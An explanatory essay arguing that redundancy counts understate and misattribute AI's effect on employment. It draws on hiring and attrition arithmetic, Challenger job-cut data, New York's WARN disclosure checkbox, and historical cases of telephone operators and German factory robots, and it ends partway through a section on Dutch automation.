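# Why organisations miss AI's workforce effects by counting only redundancies

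## What a redundancy count records and what it leaves out

A redundancy, which Americans call a layoff, is a dismissal that an employer makes because it no longer needs the job. Generative AI tools such as chatbots and coding assistants spread through workplaces after 2022. People who want to know how these tools affect employment have tended to look first at redundancies, counting how many jobs an employer cut and checking whether it blamed AI. Companies announce the figures, newspapers total them, and some US states have begun to ask for them on official forms.

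An employer that needs fewer people can avoid redundancies by leaving posts empty when staff resign, not renewing contractors, shortening hours, or expecting more from the same staff. A redundancy count misses all of these changes. It can also overstate AI's effect, because an employer may blame AI for cuts that falling sales or past over-hiring would have forced anyway. Judging AI's full effect therefore takes evidence about hiring, hours and tasks as well as dismissals, and some of that evidence suggests that the full effect is still small.

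### How staff numbers change

For any employer, over a year:

*staff at year end = staff at start + hires − voluntary leavers − redundancies*

Voluntary leavers are people who resign or retire. A separation is any departure at all, so the last two terms add up to the year's separations. (Strictly, the identity needs another term for people who die in service or whom the employer sacks for misconduct. Leaving it out changes nothing that follows.)

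The US government does the same calculation for the whole country, using JOLTS, a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls hires minus separations the "implied employment change" in its *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency classifies departures a little differently. It counts retirements, deaths and transfers as "other separations". Its category of layoffs and discharges includes people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose season has ended, so the official US layoff series covers more than redundancies.

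Even so, layoffs are a much smaller flow than quits. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) relayed official figures showing that US employers hired 5.4 million people that month and 5.3 million left. Of those who left, 3.4 million quit, while employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) put October's hiring rate at 3.4% of employment, the quit rate at 2.1% and the layoff rate at 1%, near its historic low. At that monthly quit rate, an employer that stopped recruiting would shrink by more than a fifth in a year without dismissing anyone. Real firms would shrink more slowly, since new recruits are the most likely to quit and people hold on to their jobs when nobody else is hiring. Still, ordinary turnover gives employers a lot of room to cut staff without redundancies.

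Economists call it attrition when staff numbers fall because an employer does not replace people who resign or retire. Hiring a replacement is called backfilling.

AI can change every term in the identity. Hires can fall while redundancies stay the same, as in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), where firms that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot slowed technical hiring by opening fewer positions. Voluntary departures can also fall, because employees get fewer outside offers when many firms recruit less. This keeps headcount higher and hides part of the fall in hiring.

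Some changes to work affect neither an employer's separations nor its headcount. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, agency temps, outside contractors and consultants count as staff of their employer of record, so a bank that drops thirty contract programmers reports no separations. Headcount also stays the same when a firm moves everyone to a four-day week or raises work intensity, meaning the effort, output or attention that each hour demands, or the extent to which work spreads into breaks and evenings. The content of a job can also change while its title stays the same. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, call the job "the wrong grain" for changes in content, because AI acts on tasks.

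### Ninety missing posts

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 staff and loses 100 a year to resignation and retirement. It plans to hire 130, enough to replace every leaver and add 30 posts. After adopting AI, it hires 40 people and dismisses nobody.

| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires | 130 | 40 |
| Voluntary leavers | 100 | 100 |
| Redundancies | 0 | 0 |
| Staff at year end | 1,030 | 940 |

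The firm ends the year 90 posts short of its plan, nearly 9% of the workforce it expected to have, but its redundancy count is zero. Comparing January's headcount with December's shows a fall of only 60. If all 40 recruits went into vacated posts, those 60 were lost through attrition, as people left and nobody replaced them. The other 30 were planned new posts that were never filled, so they appear in neither headcount.

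That split matters for legislation now before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November 2025, and House members introduced their own *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) the next June. The Senate text would make listed companies and federal agencies report every quarter on their AI-related layoffs and hires, the people they are retraining, and the posts they have decided not to fill because of AI. This covers far more than redundancies, but it includes unfilled posts only if someone held them at some point in the previous quarter. Over a year, the invented firm would report at most 60 posts and leave out the 30 it had planned.

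Where AI is much cheaper than people, dismissals may well account for most of the fall in employment. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which firms can take on AI workers at 70% of the human wage. In an average run, the arrival of AI reduced human employment by 12.2 people. With firing costs high enough to amount to a ban, employment still fell by 5.0, because AI filled openings that humans would otherwise have filled. Allowing dismissals added the other 7.2. Yet firms in those runs dismissed about 22 people, most of whom had found other work by the end. A count of dismissals would have overstated the net loss by more than three-quarters, while leaving out the people who were never hired. This is only a simulation, but in real labour markets too, many people who lose a job find another, and a redundancy count does not subtract them.

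The 90 missing posts are also an uncertain measure of AI's effect. A hiring shortfall is the gap between the hires an employer would have made without AI and the hires it made. Nobody observes what would have happened without AI, known as the counterfactual, so the firm's plan is used as a substitute, perhaps a poor one. If sales fell during the year and the firm would have cut its hiring from 130 to 70 even without AI, then weak sales explain 60 of the missing posts and AI explains 30. The figure of 90 can also be too low, because managers may already have trimmed the plan in the expectation that AI would take over some of the work, which economists call an anticipatory cut.

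Attribution means working out how much of a change AI caused and how much had other causes. Changes since 2022 have several possible causes besides AI. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), lists rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and the shift to remote work, which can slow learning on the job and so make junior staff less worth hiring. The US central bank began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain a fall in hiring that began between those dates.

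Researchers usually separate AI's effect from other causes with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group that received something, such as an AI tool, with the change over the same period in a group that had not yet received it. Weak sales that affect both groups equally then cancel out. The method depends on the two groups having followed the same trend beforehand, and a single employer dividing up its own 90 posts will rarely have two such groups.

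National statistics are also inconclusive. Esposito and Zhang followed employment at existing US workplaces in 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Employment there fell by 1.1 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in how much of an industry's work AI could do, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. In their simulation of an economy where AI's efficiency gains spread over about seven years, paid hours fell by at most 0.23%, which is too little for payroll data to detect. The flat record to date is therefore consistent with either a slow effect or none. Irwin's October figures lean towards no effect, at least for now, because openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that look especially vulnerable to AI.

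### Jobs as bundles of tasks

AI can change a workforce without a single dismissal by changing the tasks within jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, or distinct pieces of work, each taking a share of the week. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) base their theory of technology and employment on this idea in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their theory, production needs a range of tasks, employers give each one to people or to machines, and automation moves some of them from people to machines.

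If ten claims handlers at an insurer each spend 20% of their time writing letters to customers, an AI tool that writes the letters frees time equal to two full-time posts. The insurer could dismiss two people, or wait for two to leave, and handle the same number of claims with eight. It could also keep all ten and settle 25% more claims, because each claim now takes four-fifths of the time, provided there are more claims to settle. The handlers might spend the time on other work, such as ringing customers whose cases have gone wrong, or they might take longer over their remaining tasks and go home on time. Of these outcomes, a redundancy count records only the dismissals.

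The saving is also likely to be smaller than 20%, because someone has to check the letters. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, if AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks, and checking and correcting its work takes a fraction *v* of the original task time, the human time per unit of output falls from 1 to 1 − (1 − *v*)*a*. With *a* at 0.2 and *v* at a quarter, the result is 0.85. The ten handlers together have saved the equivalent of one and a half posts, but small savings spread across many people are hard to turn into job cuts, at least until someone rearranges the work.

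Whether posts go or output grows depends partly on how good the technology is. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take tasks from people, from a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises demand for the work people still do. In the simplest version of their model, labour's share of the value an industry creates equals the share of tasks that people perform, and the wage bill is total value multiplied by that share. If automation cuts people's share of tasks from 70% to 60%, the wage bill holds steady only if total value rises by a sixth (0.7 divided by 0.6). A far better tool might raise value that much, but one only slightly better than the people it replaces will not, and spending on labour falls. New tasks for people raise labour's share again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

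AI's effect on a job also depends on how hard it is to separate the job's tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that counting the tasks AI can do is incomplete, because labour markets price whole jobs and separating a task from the rest can be costly. A letter that follows a template is easy to separate from a handler's job, but one that depends on what the customer said over the phone is not. Freund and Mann (2026) point out in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that when a task is removed, the remaining tasks become more important. A handler who is good on the phone may therefore end up better paid, while one hired for her writing may not.

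The person whose task AI takes over also need not be the one who loses out. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which a firm can keep its top job and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. If trainees drafted letters for senior handlers and AI took over the drafting, the insurer could promote the last trainees and hire no more. The senior jobs would all survive, and the redundancy count would stay at zero.

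Exposure is a score for how far AI could do, or already does, an occupation's tasks. Adoption is a firm's or worker's actual use of an AI tool. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, and one stage need not lead to the next. Claims handlers may score high on exposure even at an insurer that has never bought the software. So far, exposure has been a weak guide to who is out of work. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. This is decent evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence about hiring, because a graduate who has never held a job has no previous occupation and so belongs to neither group.

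### Why organisations count redundancies

Redundancies come with paperwork. Each has a date, the employee's last day, and a cost, because severance pay goes through the accounts. Under the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and its state equivalents, larger employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs. Redundancies usually have a stated reason too, and states have started to add AI to the reasons on the form. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York changed its notices in 2025 to make businesses disclose whether layoffs relate to AI, that Connecticut's rules on AI-related layoffs took effect in October 2026, and that California's begin in July 2027.

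A vacancy that an employer never opens does not leave the records that a redundancy does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job opening only if a specific position exists, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A post that a manager planned and then dropped meets none of these tests. It may remain in a budget spreadsheet until the next budget replaces it. Nobody receives a letter, and the applicant who would have got the job does not know that it was dropped.

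Contractors and tasks are less well recorded than employees. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a review by the main US scientific advisory body, notes that official statistics on businesses without employees, a category that includes many freelancers, arrive years late, with the 2020 figures only appearing in summer 2023. Some independent contractors also tell survey-takers that they are ordinary employees. On tasks, the review concludes that measurement needs substantial work and suggests a regular national "task report" alongside the monthly jobs report. No statistical agency was publishing one when the review appeared.

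Employers choose the reason they state for a redundancy, and it may not be the true one. SIEPR's researchers think that some companies that cite AI are actually unwinding pandemic hiring or freeing cash to spend on AI. The second motive is hard to classify, because AI has caused the cut without doing any of the work. The same brief reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more clearly in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Employers may also have reasons not to cite AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, expects little from the new disclosures without clearer guidance: "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Giella's figures support Goldfarb's view. AI has been cited for 142,393 US job cuts so far in 2026 in one widely quoted count, but in none of the notices filed in New York in the year after the state began asking about it.

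## Challenger's job-cut count and New York's layoff notices

The figure of 142,393 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they dismiss find other jobs. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US employers announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October and 6% more than in November 2025. From January to November they announced 692,510, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

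AI first appeared among the stated reasons in 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the numbers for this year and last:

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts where the employer cited AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
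| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The total since 2023 is 214,218, and two-thirds of that came this year.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's drive to shrink the federal government, accounts for about three-fifths of the fall. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025) attributed 293,753 of that year's cuts to it. Without them, the 2025 figure drops to about 877,000, and this year's fall is 21%. Cuts for reasons other than DOGE and AI fell by about a third, from 822,000 to 550,000, while cuts blamed on AI rose by 88,000. AI may be causing more cuts, or employers may now be citing it for cuts they would have called restructuring two years ago, and the totals would look the same in either case.

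Announced cuts also don't all become redundancies, because the count includes voluntary buyouts, some cuts are years off and others never happen. Human Resources Director reports that in November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would have 20% to 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for most of both figures. The company could carry out much of the plan by not replacing people who leave, and Challenger's job-cut count would then include a fall in staff that involves few dismissals.

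This also explains why the AI figure could rise more than sixteenfold between October and November. The increase came from announcements by a few large companies, not from a matching improvement in AI's ability to do people's jobs. The count is more useful over several months than for a single month.

### Set against all US layoffs

The official survey, JOLTS, records far more layoffs than Challenger does. March 2026 allows the cleanest comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1.9 million layoffs and discharges that month, according to James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Employers blamed AI for 15,341 of the job cuts they announced in March, or 25% of the total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Challenger's total for March was therefore about 61,000. As a share of official layoffs, that is roughly 3%, and the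 cuts blamed on AI are about 0.8%.

The two series measure different things. The official series covers more than redundancies, includes small firms that make no announcements, and records layoffs when they happen. Even so, the comparison shows that a figure like November's 28% is a share only of the cuts that employers chose to announce, which are a small fraction of all layoffs. AI's share of all layoffs could also be higher than 0.8%, because the reasons the other 97% of people lost their jobs are largely unknown.

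The official November jobs report came out the day after Challenger's. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4%. The 20,992 AI cuts cannot account for the payroll loss, because they were plans, some of them running to 2030, and the payroll figure is the small difference between millions of people starting jobs and millions leaving them.

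### Cuts that AI may not have caused

Challenger does not check the reasons that employers give. Some of the cuts it counts under AI may have been made in anticipation of what AI will be able to do, and there is fairly good evidence that such cuts are common. Harvard Business Review published a December 2025 survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*, over 600 of them said their companies had made such anticipatory layoffs. Another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason, and only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they had actually put to work.

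The gap between 600 executives and 2% is somewhat exaggerated, because the 2% covers only large layoffs and the 600 seem to include cuts of any size. The survey also gives each executive equal weight, whether the firm dismissed ten people or ten thousand, so it can't be used to work out how many jobs were cut. It is also a year old, and AI tools have improved a good deal since then, so the 2% may well be higher now. Still, a large majority of these executives described cuts made ahead of the technology.

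An anticipatory cut is an effect of AI in the sense that the employer would have kept the post if nobody had expected anything of AI, and the person dismissed loses the job either way. But AI has not taken over the work. The remaining staff do it, or it goes undone, or the employer hires again. Forrester, a research firm, predicted in January 2026 that employers would reverse most of the layoffs they had attributed to AI. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who ran the executive survey, later advised employers against job cuts and hiring freezes based on what AI might one day do. If they and Forrester are right, a fair number of these jobs will come back, but the count will still include them as cuts.

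Other cuts may not even be based on expectations about AI. Critics use "AI-washing" to mean blaming AI when the real cause is weak business. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew that some layoff announcements are spin: "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." A company that says it is automating sounds better run than one that says it is losing customers. Zhao, another interviewee, thought that many of the layoffs come from moving money around. A firm cuts staff on one product to pay for another where it plans to use more AI, regardless of whether software could do the dismissed workers' jobs.

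If AI were replacing people on a large scale, each remaining worker should be producing more. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, looked for such a rise in January 2026 and found little sign of one. Researchers who surveyed finance chiefs reached a similar view, and one of them, Graham, said the productivity gains executives describe are so far more hope than fact (Fortune, 2026). The advisory firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and 80% reported workforce reductions, but those reductions had no correlation with higher returns on investment (Angelo, 2026).

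None of this rules out real replacement at particular firms. Productivity statistics are slow and noisy, and a company that gets the same work done with fewer staff may spend the savings in ways that do not raise its returns for years. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, also thinks AI was more than an excuse in the November announcements, because the consumer goods makers and insurers behind them tied automation to long-term plans for organising work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor. But Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, finds no mass replacement of workers in the data. Her judgement dates from October, well after the productivity evidence.

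In the first quarter of 2026, the polling company Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe, in their own words, the main reason they had lost their jobs. James and Pendell report that 1% named AI or automation. Challenger's 25% for March is much higher because it is a share of announced cuts, not of laid-off people. Measured against all layoffs, Challenger's AI cuts came to 0.8%, close to Gallup's figure.

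I would not make too much of the match.

Gallup surveyed only people who were still out of work, 80% of whom had lost their jobs within the past year, so it missed everyone who had already found a new one. Laid-off workers also know only the reasons their employer gave them. Many respondents mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and Gallup accepts that AI may have influenced some of those decisions.

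Gallup also found that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work. The pattern held after Gallup adjusted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. In technology, people who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Employers may be keeping people who use AI, or people who don't use it may hold the kinds of job that would have been cut anyway.

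### Posts that no employer announced

Challenger's count also leaves out some of AI's effect on jobs, because an employer that leaves a post empty has no cut to announce. The 29% of executives who had slowed their hiring in anticipation of AI would not add to the count by doing so.

Ronnie Walker, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, found signs of this in job openings. Walker reviewed what managers at nearly all of the large US companies in the S&P 500 said about their results for the third quarter of 2025. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that companies which had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year than other companies. They were also laying off staff, which Challenger can count, and AI's share of the layoffs that managers discussed rose through 2025 to just above 15%.

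Walker's finding does not establish that AI caused the drop in openings. He sorted companies by what their managers discussed, and talking about AI is a poor measure of adopting it. Companies that often discussed tariffs had also cut openings disproportionately. Some of these said they would respond to higher costs by hiring less, reducing headcount or investing in AI, so a company under pressure from tariffs could easily end up in both the AI and tariff groups, with fewer openings whether or not AI had any effect. Across the whole economy, Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and outcomes for workers. Still, his evidence shows that where AI is linked to changes in staffing, much of the change may be in recruitment, which a count of job cuts leaves out.

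Challenger's hiring figure cannot fill this gap. US employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people from January to November, 36% more than in the same months of 2025. About 487,400 of those jobs were seasonal. The remaining 191,000 or so are very few compared with the 5.4 million people whom US employers hired in September alone, and the firm does not count hiring plans that employers quietly dropped.

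### New York's checkbox

New York State tried asking employers directly whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Its version of the WARN Act requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, at least 90 days ahead according to Entrepreneur. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from employers that file these notices, and since that March the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

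Almost a year after New York began asking about AI in its layoff notices, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None of them gave AI as a reason. That was still true of all notices by May 2026, and Giella found the same in December.

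If all 162 employers had answered accurately, their answers would suggest that automation plays a part in very few of New York's large layoffs, perhaps at fewer than one employer in fifty. If automation had contributed to the layoffs at 3% of the employers who file, the chance that 162 of them would all truthfully say no would be 0.97^162, or less than 1%. At 2%, the chance would still be only about 4%.

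Employers may not be answering carefully, for several reasons. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The state has not made clear what "technological innovation or automation" covers, and employers may wonder whether AI has to be the only reason for a layoff or one of several. The reasons employers gave included economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, relocation and the sale of the business, most of which could also be true of a company that was automating.

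Employers also have little to gain from answering yes. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified their likely reluctance as an obstacle when Hochul announced the plan. Telling investors about AI may raise a company's share price, but telling the labour department brings no reward and might one day bring costs. One bill in the state legislature would give workers whose jobs are automated 90 days of continued employment or pay, or a place in a retraining programme, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for employers who wilfully break the rules. These incentives probably explain some of the gap between Challenger's 21% and New York's zero.

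The filing thresholds further limit what the notices can show. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that New York's law applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. These businesses must file when they plan to lay off at least 25 people, subject to further conditions. The federal WARN Act covers fewer layoffs. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) gives its thresholds as 100 employees and 50 layoffs at a single site, with 60 days' notice. Even under New York's stricter rules, a firm of 45 people could replace half of them with software and file nothing. So could a bank that dismissed 20 people, a state agency that dismissed 200, or a company that shrank by a tenth through attrition.

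A ticked box would also be hard to interpret, because the wording covers any automation. A warehouse that installed sorting machines should tick it, and only the follow-up question would distinguish that warehouse from an office that bought a chatbot. A company could also tick the box to look modern, as others do when they mention AI to investors.

Legislators have started to address some of these problems. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law*, introduced by State Senator Cooney in January 2026, would write the AI disclosure into the WARN Act, which would settle whether employers have to answer. California has already enacted its own version, which requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of the job losses that employers report as technological. But according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the new law leaves the filing thresholds unchanged,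 so small layoffs will stay out of the summary.

New York's legislature has gone further, with a bill that covers hiring as well as layoffs. Both houses passed it in June, and businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report annually on AI's effect on hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). An earlier proposal for such reports also covered posts left unfilled, as the federal bill from Hawley and Warner would. In August the sponsors were still calling on Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

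### Why people use these counts anyway

Both counts come out quickly. Challenger published its November figures on 3 December, when the newest official layoff figures were for October. WARN notices come before the layoffs, by 90 days in New York, so a town or training college has some time to prepare.

The notices are also public and specific. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, used them to list more than 4,000 workers who were due to lose their jobs that month. The list included 1,095 people at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream in Bakersfield, California, with a date of 19 December. Anyone can check a claim like that against what happens, unlike the answers in a survey of anonymous executives. Challenger's announcements usually name the company too, so a reporter can later ask whether the cuts took place and what the AI is doing now.

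Challenger's series is also long enough for IndustryWeek's *November Challenger Report* to compare 2025's total with every year back to 1993, and for Blumenfeld to show that insurers' 5,711 cuts beat a record set in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Surveys that ask a new question each year cannot support such comparisons. The count of cuts attributed to AI is much newer, and employers' willingness to cite AI has probably changed since 2023, so its growth is weaker evidence than growth in a series with a fixed meaning. It is more useful for deciding where to look. Insurers have announced 13,921 cuts this year, up 133%, and a researcher studying AI's effect on insurance jobs could start by asking the companies behind that number how many people they have stopped hiring.

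## Past automation: telephone operators, German factories and Dutch firms

Earlier waves of automation have left much longer records than AI has so far. Over ten or twenty years, economists can follow both the people who held a job when a machine arrived and the younger people who would have taken that job later. They have done this for American telephone exchanges, German factories and Dutch firms. A redundancy count would have captured a different share of the effects on these people in each case.

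### Telephone operators and the dial

In 1920 most Americans made a phone call by asking an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect them. Operators were mostly young women, and the job employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, which ran most of the network through regional companies, then began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves.

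Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers to work out when each city changed to dial telephones. Preparing a city took two or three years, but the change itself took minutes, while engineers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new machines. The main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed by 1940. They used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare young women in cities with and without dial telephones, before and after each change. They concentrated on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 because AT&T hired few others as operators.

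This comparison only works if AT&T's companies did not choose cities according to how easily young women there could find other work. Population was by far the best predictor of which cities changed over and when, and the study adjusts for it. Beyond that, the timing looks fairly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939. Before the changeovers, young women's employment had also followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

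After a city switched to dial, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that the dial system cut "employment opportunities for operators by about two-thirds". The phrase "employment opportunities" was apt because much of the loss fell on women who had not yet applied.

Internal AT&T memos put operator turnover at up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that wanted to keep 100 operators had to hire 40 women a year, or 400 over a decade. If dial cut the number of operators it needed to 20, it would need only eight recruits a year. Over ten years, it would hire 320 fewer women and dismiss at most 80. Even a complete count of redundancies would cover only a fifth of the 400 people affected, or less if some of the 80 left voluntarily.

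National headcounts also hid the change. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's census figures, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell 16%, from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940. The number who were young, white, American-born women fell much further, from about 108,000 to 42,000. The number of other operators, most of them older women, rose by about 36,000, partly because the calls that still needed an operator, such as long-distance ones, required experience. The Depression also discouraged recruitment, so the switch to dial does not explain the whole shift.

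The British government said it would rely on attrition. According to Hansard (1931), the record of Parliament, Clement Attlee, then the minister responsible for the telephone service, was asked about operators whom automatic exchanges in London would displace. He expected the growth of the network and "wastage among the operating staff" (attrition) to make room for them in other exchanges. According to Hansard (1932), a later minister gave much the same answer about staff "rendered redundant" across the country. These were forecasts, and ministers had reason to sound reassuring. But if they were right, there would have been almost no dismissals, even though exchanges no longer needed many of the young women they would otherwise have hired.

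### What happened to the women

The lost operator jobs did not leave later cohorts of young women out of work. Among young women in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a city changed over. The share working in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5, together offsetting nearly nine-tenths of the fall. Women in their early twenties moved into secretarial jobs that paid about the same, while teenagers were more likely to wait tables. On average, the new jobs paid about 1% less for the whole group and 2% less for those aged 16 to 20.

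The estimated change in the share of young women who had any job was close to zero, at 0.03 percentage points. But the standard error is 0.43 points and the total loss of operator jobs equalled 0.66 points of the young female population, so the data cannot quite rule out that all of those jobs vanished without replacement. The wage evidence is weaker still, too imprecise to detect a change of 10% in either direction. The growth in secretarial work makes it more believable that other jobs replaced the lost ones, because most of it came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Lawyers and doctors may already have wanted secretaries but struggled to recruit them while the telephone company was hiring so many young women.

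Existing operators did worse. Most had married and changed their names by the next census ten years later, so Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees built by amateur genealogists to link about 27,000 of them across the two censuses. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from her own neighbourhood.

About 16 of every 100 telephone operators in cities that switched to dial still had the job ten years later, a third fewer than the roughly 24 in cities that kept their switchboards. Most operators would have left anyway, so their departures do not show up as losses. Women over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job, and those in dial cities were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all than those in cities that kept their switchboards. Among operators of any age who were still working, those in dial cities were about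 ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Only about one of the eight found another job in the telephone industry. In a 1933 report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, the US Women's Bureau traced 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after the change. The telephone company had re-employed 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

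A redundancy count would have missed most of the lost operator jobs, but most of the women who would have filled those jobs found other work. Older operators, some of whom a redundancy count would have included, suffered the largest losses that Feigenbaum and Gross could measure. A list of dismissed operators would therefore have been more useful for deciding whom to compensate than an estimate of unfilled posts.

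### Robots in German factories

German manufacturers installed large numbers of industrial robots between 1994 and 2014. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied the effects with social security records that follow individual workers from job to job. They knew how many robots each industry had bought nationally but not where the robots stood, so they estimated each county's exposure from its mix of industries:

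*predicted exposure of a county = sum over industries of (industry's share of county jobs × robots added nationally per worker in that industry)*

Carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over the period. The predicted increase in a county where one worker in ten made cars would therefore be about 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone, though a particular plant there may have bought none.

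German counties more exposed to robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained service jobs, especially in services to local businesses, and total employment did not change. Yet existing manufacturing workers stayed longer at their plants where exposure was higher. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that robots had not increased these workers' risk of displacement. Many of them took on different tasks for the same employer, usually in better-paid and less routine occupations.

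Manufacturing employment fell because plants hired fewer young people. School leavers who would once have started in a factory joined service firms instead, and more of them went to university rather than into vocational training. None of them lost a factory job, so the change is visible only by comparing what they did with what they would otherwise have done.

A redundancy count would have been more misleading here than in the telephone case. Robots were reducing the number of posts in German manufacturing, while the people already working in the factories were keeping their jobs for longer. Anyone judging the robots by dismissals might have concluded that they were creating job security. That was partly true for existing staff, but the average covers different outcomes. Earnings rose for those who stayed, while those who had to leave their plant or industry lost a good deal and did not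 easily recover.

Young people may not have lost out overall. More of them got degrees, and Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on them could be positive.

### Dutch firms that spent heavily on automation

The Dutch evidence points the other way. In reviewing earlier automation, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* contrasts Germany, where young entrants bore the adjustment, with the Netherlands, where automation displaced existing workers. The Dutch finding comes from Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*

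Bessen, Goos and colleagues had a record of what each Dutch firm spent on automation, which the German researchers lacked. Statistics Netherlands asks businesses how much they pay outside suppliers for automation services, including custom software and the automation of physical work. Most firms spend little in most years and then a lot in one. The researchers treated a year as a spike when automation's share of a firm's costs was at least three times its usual level. They then followed people who had worked at the firm for at least three years before the spike.

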